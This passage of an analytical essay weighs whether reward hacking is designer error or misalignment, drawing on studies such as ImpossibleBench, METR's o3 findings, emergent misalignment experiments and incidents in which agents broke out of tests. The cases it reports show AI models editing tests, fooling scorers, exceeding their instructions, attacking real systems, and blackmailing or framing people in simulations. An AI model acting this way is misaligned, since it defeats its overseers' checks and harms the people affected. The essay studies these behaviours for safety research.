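A low rate of misbehaviour, even if measured accurately, may not mean low risk. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave. If misbehaviour became ten times rarer but each case did a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm would rise tenfold.

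### A narrower first premise

The argument began with the premise that no finite objective covers everything its designer wants. For a small enough task this is false, and for many larger tasks it is true but harmless. A narrower premise fits the evidence better:

*In an open-ended domain, designers can't rely on an objective that they fix in advance to rule out, by itself, every high-scoring behaviour they would reject, if the system optimises it hard enough to find such behaviours.*

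This premise is about what designers can count on, so a system that happens never to misbehave doesn't refute it. The methods in this section don't refute it either, because a designer who adds a monitor, a quantiliser or a person who can intervene is no longer relying on the objective alone.

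## Does "designer error" explain a failure that no designer could rule out?

If the narrower premise is true, the reward behind the CoastRunners boat was incomplete, but so were the objectives behind many systems that behaved well. Incompleteness therefore can't explain why the boat circled while those systems worked, much as oxygen in the air can't explain why one warehouse burned down and the one next door didn't.

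This is the most precise version of the charge that "designer error" explains nothing. It is right about incompleteness in general, but whether it also applies to a particular mistake in a particular objective depends on what we want explained.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of science have argued that a request for an explanation usually contains a hidden comparison. Bas van Fraassen's example in *The Scientific Image* (1980) is the question of why Adam ate the apple. Someone who asks it may want to know why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

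Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) proposes that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. His example is paresis, a late complication that only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. If Jones has paresis, his syphilis explains why he has it and Smith, who never had syphilis, doesn't. But it can't explain why Jones has paresis and Doe doesn't if Doe had syphilis too.

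We can compare the boat with several things:

- A boat that earned points for progress around the same track would probably have raced. The difference is the score.
- A boat with the same score on a track without a lagoon would probably have raced too. The difference is the track.
- People who played the same game with the same score mostly tried to win. The difference is the player.

Each answer cites something specific. The objective is incomplete in all of these cases, so none of the answers cites incompleteness. Incompleteness does explain a more general contrast, such as why loopholes in the definition of success trouble people who train racing agents but not people who write chess programs. A designer therefore explains very little about the boat by saying "our reward was incomplete", but a good deal by saying "our score rewarded the same three targets over and over again".

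### Some loophole, or this one

A defender of the charge might reply that no designer could have ruled out gaming, so no designer's mistake can account for it. This reply confuses two claims:

1. Every objective leaves some loophole open.
2. Some loophole is left open by every objective.

If L(o, x) means that objective o leaves loophole x open, the first claim is ∀o ∃x L(o, x) and the second is ∃x ∀o L(o, x). They differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but the second doesn't follow from the first.

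Even if every long book contains a misprint, it doesn't follow that some misprint is one no proofreader could catch. If a publisher misspells the author's name on the cover, carelessness explains the mistake, even though a more careful publisher would still have missed a comma error inside the book.

The arguments in earlier sections support at most the first claim, and only for open-ended domains. To prove that no designer could have stopped the boat from circling, one would have to prove that every score OpenAI could have used rewarded circling. That is false, because a score that counted each target only once would have given the boat points for only three targets, however long it circled.

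A better reply for the defender is that even if OpenAI had closed this loophole, the boat might have found another, as happens when a system moves to the nearest unblocked strategy. If burglars try every door and window of a house with several weak locks, an open back door explains why they came in at the back, but it may not explain why they got in at all. In the same way, a designer's mistake might explain the form the gaming took without explaining why there was any. It explains why there was any only if the system would not have gamed the corrected objective. That depends on the particular system and task, so the general premise doesn't settle it.

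### How people pick out "the" cause

The boat circled because the score rewarded repeated hits, the targets in the lagoon reappeared, and the algorithm searched for high scores. If any of these had been missing, the boat wouldn't have circled, yet people tend to call just one of them the cause.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied this habit in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They observed that people treat normal conditions as background and select whatever departs from them as the cause. After an ordinary fire, we blame a dropped cigarette and don't mention oxygen. But if a factory excludes oxygen from part of its process and some leaks in, we say the oxygen caused the fire. When flowers die for lack of water, we name the gardener's failure to water them as the cause, rather than anyone else's, because watering them was the gardener's job.

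Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe tested a mechanical version in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. The two wires contribute equally to the short circuit, but people were much more willing to say that the red wire caused it. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal factor is often the one worth changing.

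If they are right, anyone who attributes a failure to designer error is claiming that the designer fell below a standard of competent design. That standard could be a modest one, such as watching what a trained agent does before trusting its score, which some designers meet and others don't. It can't be completeness, because every designer falls short of that in an open-ended domain, and the charge that "designer error" is an empty explanation would then succeed.

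Whether OpenAI made an error with the boat also depends on the standard. It followed the convention of the time by using the game's own score, so it did nothing abnormal by that standard. Relying on the score without testing it would now be a mistake under the stricter standard that Dharna and colleagues recommend.

The report's two opening readings of gaming may also reflect different standards of what is normal. An algorithm that maximises its score is behaving normally, so Krakovna and colleagues looked for the fault in the task. People expect an assistant like o3 to respect an intention it can state correctly, so METR looked for the fault in the model. The two groups can agree about everything that contributed to a failure and still disagree about which part was abnormal.

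### The same tests and different models

Experiments can separate these contributions by keeping the task fixed and changing the system, or the reverse. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. They adapted two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), by changing the tests to contradict the written description of the task. In one version, a single test requires the wrong answer. In the other, an extra test contradicts a correct one, so that the same calculation has to give both 4 and 5, for example.

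The models could read and edit the tests, and had several attempts at each task. In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues instructed them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had almost certainly cheated. When the tests contained one wrong answer, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on the software repairs but only 2.9 percent of the time on the short problems.

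The table shows some results for tests that contradict each other.

| Task and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | up to 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs, with an option to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

On the short problems, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when only the instructions changed, so the designer's instructions explain that difference. With the strict instructions, o3 still cheated on a third of the problems and GPT-5 on almost none, a difference that only the model can explain. The faulty tests were there in every run, so they explain neither difference, although no model could have cheated in this way without them.

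Which fixes work also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the contradictory software repair tasks, about as often as GPT-5, but the option to hand over the task reduced its cheating much less. It mostly cheated by editing the tests, so making them read-only was particularly effective. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once passed two contradictory tests by creating a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, which making the tests read-only would not prevent.

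The absolute rates need some caution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 software repairs with one wrong answer, and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests, because the altered test files were broken. A model that edits a broken file may be trying to fix it. Comparisons between models are safer because all the models were given the same files.

Strict instructions did not work as well everywhere. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid results reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

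### The same model in different company

A later experiment with problems from ImpossibleBench shows how much a model's surroundings can affect its behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Every agent had instructions not to cheat on the tests. The table shows how often agents cheated with and without one accepted cheat in the record.

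| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

One sentence could make a large difference. When Vaid told single agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent cheat. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and weren't given that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A designer might add the sentence as a harmless description of the process. It largely explains the cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna, but seeing a cheat accepted, which is stronger encouragement, had no effect on Opus 5.5.

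We shouldn't conclude that each model has a fixed tendency to cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study that ranked the developers in the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. We therefore can't assign fixed shares of the responsibility for a failure to the objective and the system, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

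Even if the difference lies in the model, we can still ask how it got there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reports no clear trend with capability in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and it thinks that training methods substantially affect how often models cheat.

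In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that most of the models tested searched for leaked solutions to hard coding problems even though none were available. Gui attributes this to earlier training on tasks that did leak their answers, which would place the fault with an earlier designer. But Lipton's test applies here too. Every developer's training is incomplete, so incompleteness can't explain why their models differ, but a difference in whether the training tasks contained the answers can. Gui didn't inspect the models' training, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

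### The same reward and a larger network

In an older experiment, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept each faulty reward fixed and changed how capable the agent was. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward and also measured the true reward.

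In the traffic task, self-driving cars blocked a slip road to raise the average speed. Pan and colleagues found that only the larger networks did this. Small ones let the car on the slip road merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 90 kilometres an hour and cover the next three kilometres in two minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 100 kilometres an hour, and the average speed, counting the waiting car as zero, rises to about 95. But if the waiting car takes an hour to cover the same three kilometres, the average journey time rises to about 4.6 minutes.

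The small and large networks had the same reward for average speed, so the large networks' greater capability, not the reward, explains why only they blocked the road. But the choice to reward speed instead of journey time is a good explanation of why a large network blocked the road rather than letting the car merge, because blocking would have been the worse option under a reward for short journeys.

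In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden and came with a change in the kind of behaviour. All nine rewards were imperfect, so imperfection alone doesn't explain why only five led to a decline, but the kind of imperfection might. Four rewards measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a decline. Four replaced, added or left out something important, and three of these led to a decline. The last measured the right thing in too small an area, and it led to a decline. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that some mistakes in a reward matter much more than others.

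Two of the verdicts are debatable. One Atari reward caused no decline as networks grew, but it did cause one when an agent trained for longer. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's total costs as the true reward, so they counted larger networks as failing when those networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk to health but cost more. A patient who cared more about health than money would not call that a failure.

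Pan and colleagues conclude that designers will need to specify rewards more carefully as agents become more capable. That emphasis suits their experiment, because the traffic agents had no description of the task apart from their reward. Zhong and colleagues present their cheating rates as a measure of how prone each model is to cheat, which also suits their experiment, because the coding models received written instructions that ruled out what they did.

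### Three questions to ask about a failure

To find out whether designer error explains a particular failure, we can ask three questions:

- *Could ordinary review have found the gap?* If not, the designer may have met any reasonable standard, and "error" is the wrong word. (Whether missing a findable gap makes someone culpable is a further question.)
- *Would a fix have held?* If the system would have found another loophole, the mistake explains only the form of the gaming.
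- *Do other systems game the same objective?* If most do, the objective is probably what matters. If only one does, we should look at that system.

The answers differ for three cases that Dharna and colleagues describe.

| Case | Findable by review? | Did a fix hold? | Do others game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | Yes | Yes | Similar agents do |
| Hide-and-seek | Partly | Each fix led to new exploits | Both teams did |
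| CoastRunners | Probably | Unknown | Not most people |

In the first case, Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red, so he rewarded it for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. The agent left the first house but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different screens. Researchers already knew that agents with this kind of reward can get stuck watching anything that keeps changing, a failure called the "noisy TV" problem. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. An agent that registered only that flowers were present, not their exact pixels, wouldn't have had this problem, so the system's design contributed too. Still, the badly chosen threshold explains the failure well, because raising it was enough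 to end the behaviour.

In the second case, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The first version had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. A reviewer might well have noticed the missing boundary. The researchers added walls around the playing area and a penalty for leaving it, which stopped this. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the outer walls.

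These bugs were harder to foresee than a missing boundary, and the reward for winning was not obviously wrong. The missing boundary explains why the hiders ran away, but not why agents kept finding exploits. That explanation has to include the strength of their search and the simulator's many flaws. Both teams found exploits, which also counts against blaming a quirk of one team, though the same researchers trained both in the same way.

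In CoastRunners, someone who knew that the targets reappeared could have worked out that circling might score well, and anyone who watched the trained boat could see that it did. People who played the game saw the same score and mostly raced, but they also knew what a race was. A closer comparison is a later miniature boat race on a three-by-three grid, which Pan and colleagues list among the known examples of reward hacking. It suggests that the problem wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's agent. OpenAI proposed remedies in its post but didn't report correcting the score and training the boat again, so we don't know whether it would have finished the race or found somewhere else to collect points.

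## Is "designer error" another name for misalignment?

Even if the score fully explains why the CoastRunners boat circled, the boat may still have been misaligned, because misalignment describes the state the boat was in rather than how the failure came about. Whether a boat with the wrong score also counts as misaligned depends on what misalignment means, and people who work on AI disagree about that.

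### Broad and narrow definitions

On the broadest definition, a system is misaligned whenever it pursues something other than what the relevant people want, whatever the reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the idea this way when they say a designer and a system conflict as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. The boat was misaligned in this sense because it pursued points when OpenAI wanted it to race.

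Someone can accept this definition and still blame the designer, because a designer's error can cause misalignment, as an infection causes a fever. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) takes this kind of view of incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. It attributes them to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues", and says that defects in training tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

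The narrowest definition of misalignment covers only systems that have learned wrong aims of their own. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had called the same events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. One reason for this judgment was that Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

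*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) takes a position in between. It defines the alignment problem broadly, as the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. It treats both gaming a faulty reward and learning misaligned goals as part of that challenge, but discusses them separately.

The last step of the argument, that gaming is misalignment, depends on which definition we use. The broad definition makes it almost a tautology, so it needs no support from the earlier steps about finite objectives, and it adds nothing to the observation that the boat did something nobody wanted. Under the narrow definition, it is a substantial claim about what a system has learned, and the incompleteness of the system's objective can't prove it.

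### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

Researchers often divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the reward and what the designer wants. Inner alignment is the match between the reward and what the trained system pursues. The boat had an outer alignment problem because the game's score didn't reward racing.

Inner alignment can fail even when the reward is correct. Ngo and colleagues describe a simple simulated world in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. There were more boxes than keys during training. When the later test reversed this, the agent competently collected many keys, most of which it could not use.

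Suppose a training level has 3 keys and 10 boxes. An agent whose goal is to collect keys and an agent whose goal is to open boxes will both pick up all 3 keys, so the reward doesn't favor either one during training. In a test with 10 keys and 3 boxes, the box-opening agent needs only 3 keys, but the key-collecting agent still tries to get all 10. The reward gives nothing for the 7 spare keys, which is what the designer would want.

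In goal misgeneralisation, a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designer didn't intend. It differs from capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent, for example by bumping into walls it hasn't seen before. Ngo and colleagues point out that improving the system's abilities, the usual remedy for incompetence, can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. For example, an agent that collects useless keys will collect more of them if it gets better at predicting where keys are.

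Correcting the reward wouldn't help the key collector, but adding training levels with spare keys probably would. So the designers contributed to the failure by varying the levels too little. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so by their standard this task is also badly specified. But if "designer error" is used that broadly, it covers nearly every failure of a trained system, including failures where the reward was right.

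Outer and inner failures are harder to tell apart in language models because outsiders rarely see the rewards used to train them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human judgements, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, though its developers hadn't intended it to. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that the model had learned an overly general goal of answering questions. But a reward that mistakenly favoured such answers would have produced the same behaviour.

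The narrow definition also assumes that a system has goals. Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. The boat's agent might have done that, or it might only have learned which way to steer at each point in the lagoon, and the boat would have gone round in the same circles in either case.

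### One without the other

Designer error and misalignment are different, because each can occur without the other. In Vaid's experiment with faulty coding tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Writing such a test by accident would be a designer error, but a model that doesn't exploit it isn't misaligned in any of the senses above. With the key collector, the reward was correct but the system still pursued the wrong thing.

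In one usage, "misaligned" is just another name for the designer's error. Some people call a reward itself misaligned, or "outer misaligned", when it differs from what the designer wants. Ngo and colleagues define a misspecified reward in nearly the same words, as one that fails to correspond to its designer's actual preferences. Calling the reward "misaligned" instead of "misspecified" adds no information about the failure. Learning more would require looking at the system that trained on the reward.

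### What o3 could report about its own cheating

METR's questions to o3 were an early attempt to do this. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled a setting that the software needed to measure the running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

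To raise the apparent stakes, METR also told o3 that Stanford researchers would use its code in Alzheimer's research, and asked it not to take shortcuts. The model still proposed a hack in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell that the story was contrived. The people METR paid to do its tasks earned more for better scores, so they also had a reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who did so in a comparable way. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

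Although o3 could recognise cheating, it sometimes cheated. An earlier version cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on a second set, perhaps because it could read the entire scoring program there.

An answer given afterwards is also weak evidence of what guided the model while it worked. A person can recognise a mistake when asked about it without having noticed it at the time. METR therefore had OpenAI run an automated check on o3's private reasoning for 2,752 earlier queries, and OpenAI returned the 15 most suspicious examples and 10 random ones. In the suspicious examples, METR found that o3 had reasoned about cheating in much the same terms as it used in its answers. This suggests that at least some of o3's cheating was deliberate, but METR had no access to the training that led to it.

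### Watching the recognition develop

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked this recognition during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit in three known ways. They used a complete set of tests to check whether the programs worked, but those results did not affect the reward.

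At regular points in training, they showed the model a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how someone might exploit any difference between the two. The model saw no test results. Two other language models graded its answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with the grades 92 percent of the time.

| What the model could do or did | Training step, approximately |
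|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution was correct | 27 |
| Predict whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
| Explain how to exploit the difference | 103 |
| Cheat in at least a quarter of its solutions, twice running | 164 |

The model's pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent.

The model's assessment of the cheats also changed during training. When Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of cheating solutions at step 40, it defended them as correct in its reasoning in 82 percent of cases. At step 200, it defended them in 14 percent of cases and acknowledged they were wrong in 74 percent. In one example from late in training, the model wrote in its reasoning that its trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests, and it decided to submit it anyway.

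They also found patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing those patterns lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points and barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary coding problems, from 61 to 59 percent. So the recognition seems to have played some part in the cheating and wasn't just something the model could talk about. (Removing the patterns also made the model fail more often in ordinary ways, so it isn't a clean cure.)

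These results undermine one common version of the designer-error view, that a system games its objective because nobody told it what the designer wanted. That was probably true of the CoastRunners agent. In this experiment, the tests used for the reward lacked information about the task, but late in training the model could supply that information itself and still submitted the cheat.

### But training rewarded the score

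A defender of the designer-error reading can reply that it doesn't matter what the model recognised. Training rewarded the model for passing tests, so it learned to pass them, and rewarding it for working programs would have taught it to write those.

Beigi and colleagues tested this reply in an experiment. At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40 percent of its solutions, they copied it several times and continued training each copy on a different reward. One copy was rewarded using the complete tests, and its cheating fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. This supports the reply, because changing only the reward nearly ended the cheating.

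But the copy could still identify and explain the cheats about as well as before. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, the copy returned to sustained cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had changed what the model did without removing the skill that made cheating easy. A random reward, by contrast, returned its recognition of the cheats most of the way to its starting level.

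We shouldn't treat that leftover skill as a wrong aim, because an honest software tester also needs to know how a program could fool a set of tests. Beigi and colleagues say a model could use the same ability cooperatively. Their experiment covered only coding tasks with three known exploits, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens when people judge the answers.

A study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research comes closer to measuring aims. The researchers trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the program would reward, and increasingly so as training progressed.

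This fits the reply too, since o3's training presumably rewarded it for satisfying graders. But the reply only explains how o3 came to favour the grader over the people it worked for. Favouring the grader is misalignment on the broad definition and at least evidence of it on the narrow one. A faulty reward can cause misalignment, so showing that the reward was faulty doesn't show that the system is aligned.

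### The same reward and different lessons

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also began to misbehave in other ways. Rogero's examples include deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Later training on human judgements removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better.

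Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the main parts of this experiment. They trained a 70-billion-parameter open model, Llama 3.3, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and hinted at ways to cheat. In some runs, they added a sentence saying that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They tested each model on tasks unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. An automated auditor scored eight further kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers averaged all ten scores.

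| Training | Learned to cheat | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | Clear increase |
| Faulty tests, with permission to cheat | Yes | About the same as for models that never learned to cheat |
| Tests without the loopholes | No | No clear increase |

The models in the first two rows trained on the same problems, with the same faulty tests, and both groups learned to cheat. The reward was equally incomplete for both, so its incompleteness can't explain why the misbehaviour spread in only one group, but the sentence of permission can. Designers wrote that sentence, so their choices still shaped the result, though the choice that mattered here was not about the reward.

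The experiment also gives a practical reason to keep "gaming" and "misaligned aims" as separate terms. A developer who counted only instances of cheating would rate the first two groups equally badly, but only one of them was noticeably more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance. Before the training on faulty tests, they had it read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when they challenged it. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not read the documents. Its four runs ended with average scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, its runs would have had the four highest of the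 nine scores only about once in 126 times.

So a model's stated view of cheating may be a poor guide to what it learns from cheating, which is another reason to be careful with o3's ten answers. The permission result also calls for caution, because Jose and Stastny used only one model, and a separate attempt to repeat Anthropic's experiment, which they cite, found no measurable benefit from giving permission.

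Anthropic has since run an experiment closer to its commercial training. It trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found models could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. According to Anthropic, neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. The company concludes that a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to do serious harm to complete a task, but it doesn't think cheating is the only source of such problems.

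### One event with two labels

The incidents that Anthropic described in two ways were six test runs in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 runs. The test was a hacking exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company that hosted the test.

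This supports the label "operational failure". The testers had given the models a false belief, and attacking computers was the task. A system can act on a false belief without having a wrong aim. As Anthropic put it, whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on what the model understands about its situation.

But the misconfiguration explains less about what the models did once the evidence changed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be an unacceptable real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. A third, internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that the scenarios differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, its August account describes two alignment problems that fit the models that continued: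 reasoning that protects a convenient belief, and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Open internet access can't be the full explanation either. In a separate incident that Anthropic mentions, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

The attack on Hugging Face fits both labels even more clearly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents involved were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring program worked so they could fool it, and cared less about finding the answers. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, and METR thinks it pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The impossible tasks were a fault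 in the test, but the instructions clearly limited the agents to one method, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was out of scope.

The actual scoring rule also doesn't explain much of what the agents did. They had already worked out how to produce the text that counted as a correct answer, and METR understands that submitting it would have earned them full marks. They didn't submit it because they believed a second check would examine how they had obtained it. They put enormous effort into defeating this check, which OpenAI didn't have. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for other agents, which a reward for passing one's own test wouldn't obviously encourage.

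One researcher suggested to METR that earlier training in collaboration might explain this behaviour. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know whether a bad reward taught it to the agents or they learned it despite a good one. METR also relied heavily on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous records, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

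### What an incident record should list separately

Public databases of AI incidents tend to merge these questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one whose entries are partly AI-generated. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)", which explains the models' behaviour by the state of the test. The entry has fields for the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but none for what the models had recognised when they acted.

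METR has proposed a longer list of questions for investigators, which The Decoder summarised. They cover the conditions of the incident, the safeguards in place, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. We can answer similar questions about the two cases from the accounts by METR and Anthropic.

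| Question | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Claude and the three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| What were the instructions? | Use only one specified weakness | Find the hidden text; no internet access |
| What was wrong with the test? | Many impossible tasks; agents could escape isolation | Open internet access |
| What did the system recognise? | That the attack was out of scope | Varied from model to model |
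| What was it apparently trying to do? | Learn how to fool the scorer | Complete the exercise |
| Which safeguards were off? | Filters for hacking requests, on GPT-5.6 Sol | The usual filters and monitoring |
| What in training might explain it? | Outside METR's investigation | Possibly tasks that rewarded cheating |

Someone who reads only the second row will call both cases designer error, and someone who reads only the third will probably call the Hugging Face case misalignment. After reading all the rows, they could agree on the facts and still define "misalignment" differently.

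The last row is the hardest to fill in, because it requires evidence that only the developer has. The links between the other rows are easier to test. Anthropic says it is rerunning its models with targeted changes to the environment. If a model that knows it has internet access leaves real companies alone, the false instruction probably led to the attack. If it attacks them anyway, the misconfiguration explains only how it reached them.

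## What can designers fairly be blamed for?

An investigator could fill in every row of such a table and still not know whom to blame, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Suppose a driver has her first seizure and her car knocks down a garden wall. She caused the damage, and she ought to tell the wall's owner what happened. Blaming her would be unfair because she had no warning, but depending on local law, she or her insurer may still have to pay for the wall.

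We can ask the same four questions about a designer whose system misbehaves:

- Causal responsibility: did the designer's choices help to bring about the failure?
- Duty to answer: does the designer owe anyone an explanation?
- Moral blame: did the designer do something wrong without a good excuse?
- Legal liability: can a court make the designer pay compensation or a penalty?

OpenAI's choice of score helped cause the boat's circling, and OpenAI answered for it by publishing an account. Neither fact settles whether anyone deserved blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that debates about AI often leave the word "responsibility" vague. One kind they list is active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. They imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes it isn't her job to reduce her product's bad effects. She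 may be able to account for everything that has gone wrong so far and still be failing in this duty.

### The excuse from impossibility

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can". A lifeguard isn't to blame for failing to rescue a swimmer on a beach 50 miles away. Designers could use the same principle to excuse themselves:

1. Nobody is to blame for failing to do what they could not have done.
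2. In an open-ended domain, nobody can write an objective that rules out every unacceptable way to score well.
3. So nobody is to blame for writing an objective that leaves some such way open.
4. So nobody is to blame when a system takes that way and does harm.

Spizzirri, who calls failures such as reward hacking structural, would accept the second premise. If we accept it too, the third step follows, but the fourth does not. A surgeon can't guarantee that a patient will survive, but we may blame her if she doesn't wash her hands and the patient dies of an infection. Similarly, even if there is a limit to what designers can achieve, we may blame them for falling far short of it.

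The designers of the coding agent that loosened sensor thresholds while maintaining an electricity grid could not have listed every harmful thing it might do. But they could have asked a colleague to look for ways to cheat the reward, trained the agent less intensively, and tested it on a copy of the grid's software. They could have kept it away from the live grid at first, watched what it changed, and made sure that someone could stop it. They could also have decided not to use such an agent. A driver with worn-out brakes can't stop at a red light, but we blame her for the crash if she knew about the brakes and drove anyway. In the same way, being unable to write a complete objective doesn't excuse a designer for relying on an incomplete one, unless the designer had no choice.

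The study of contracts leads to a similar standard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists can't expect complete contracts, so they try to work out which incomplete contract is best. The two want AI researchers to do the same with rewards, a task that designers can do well or badly.

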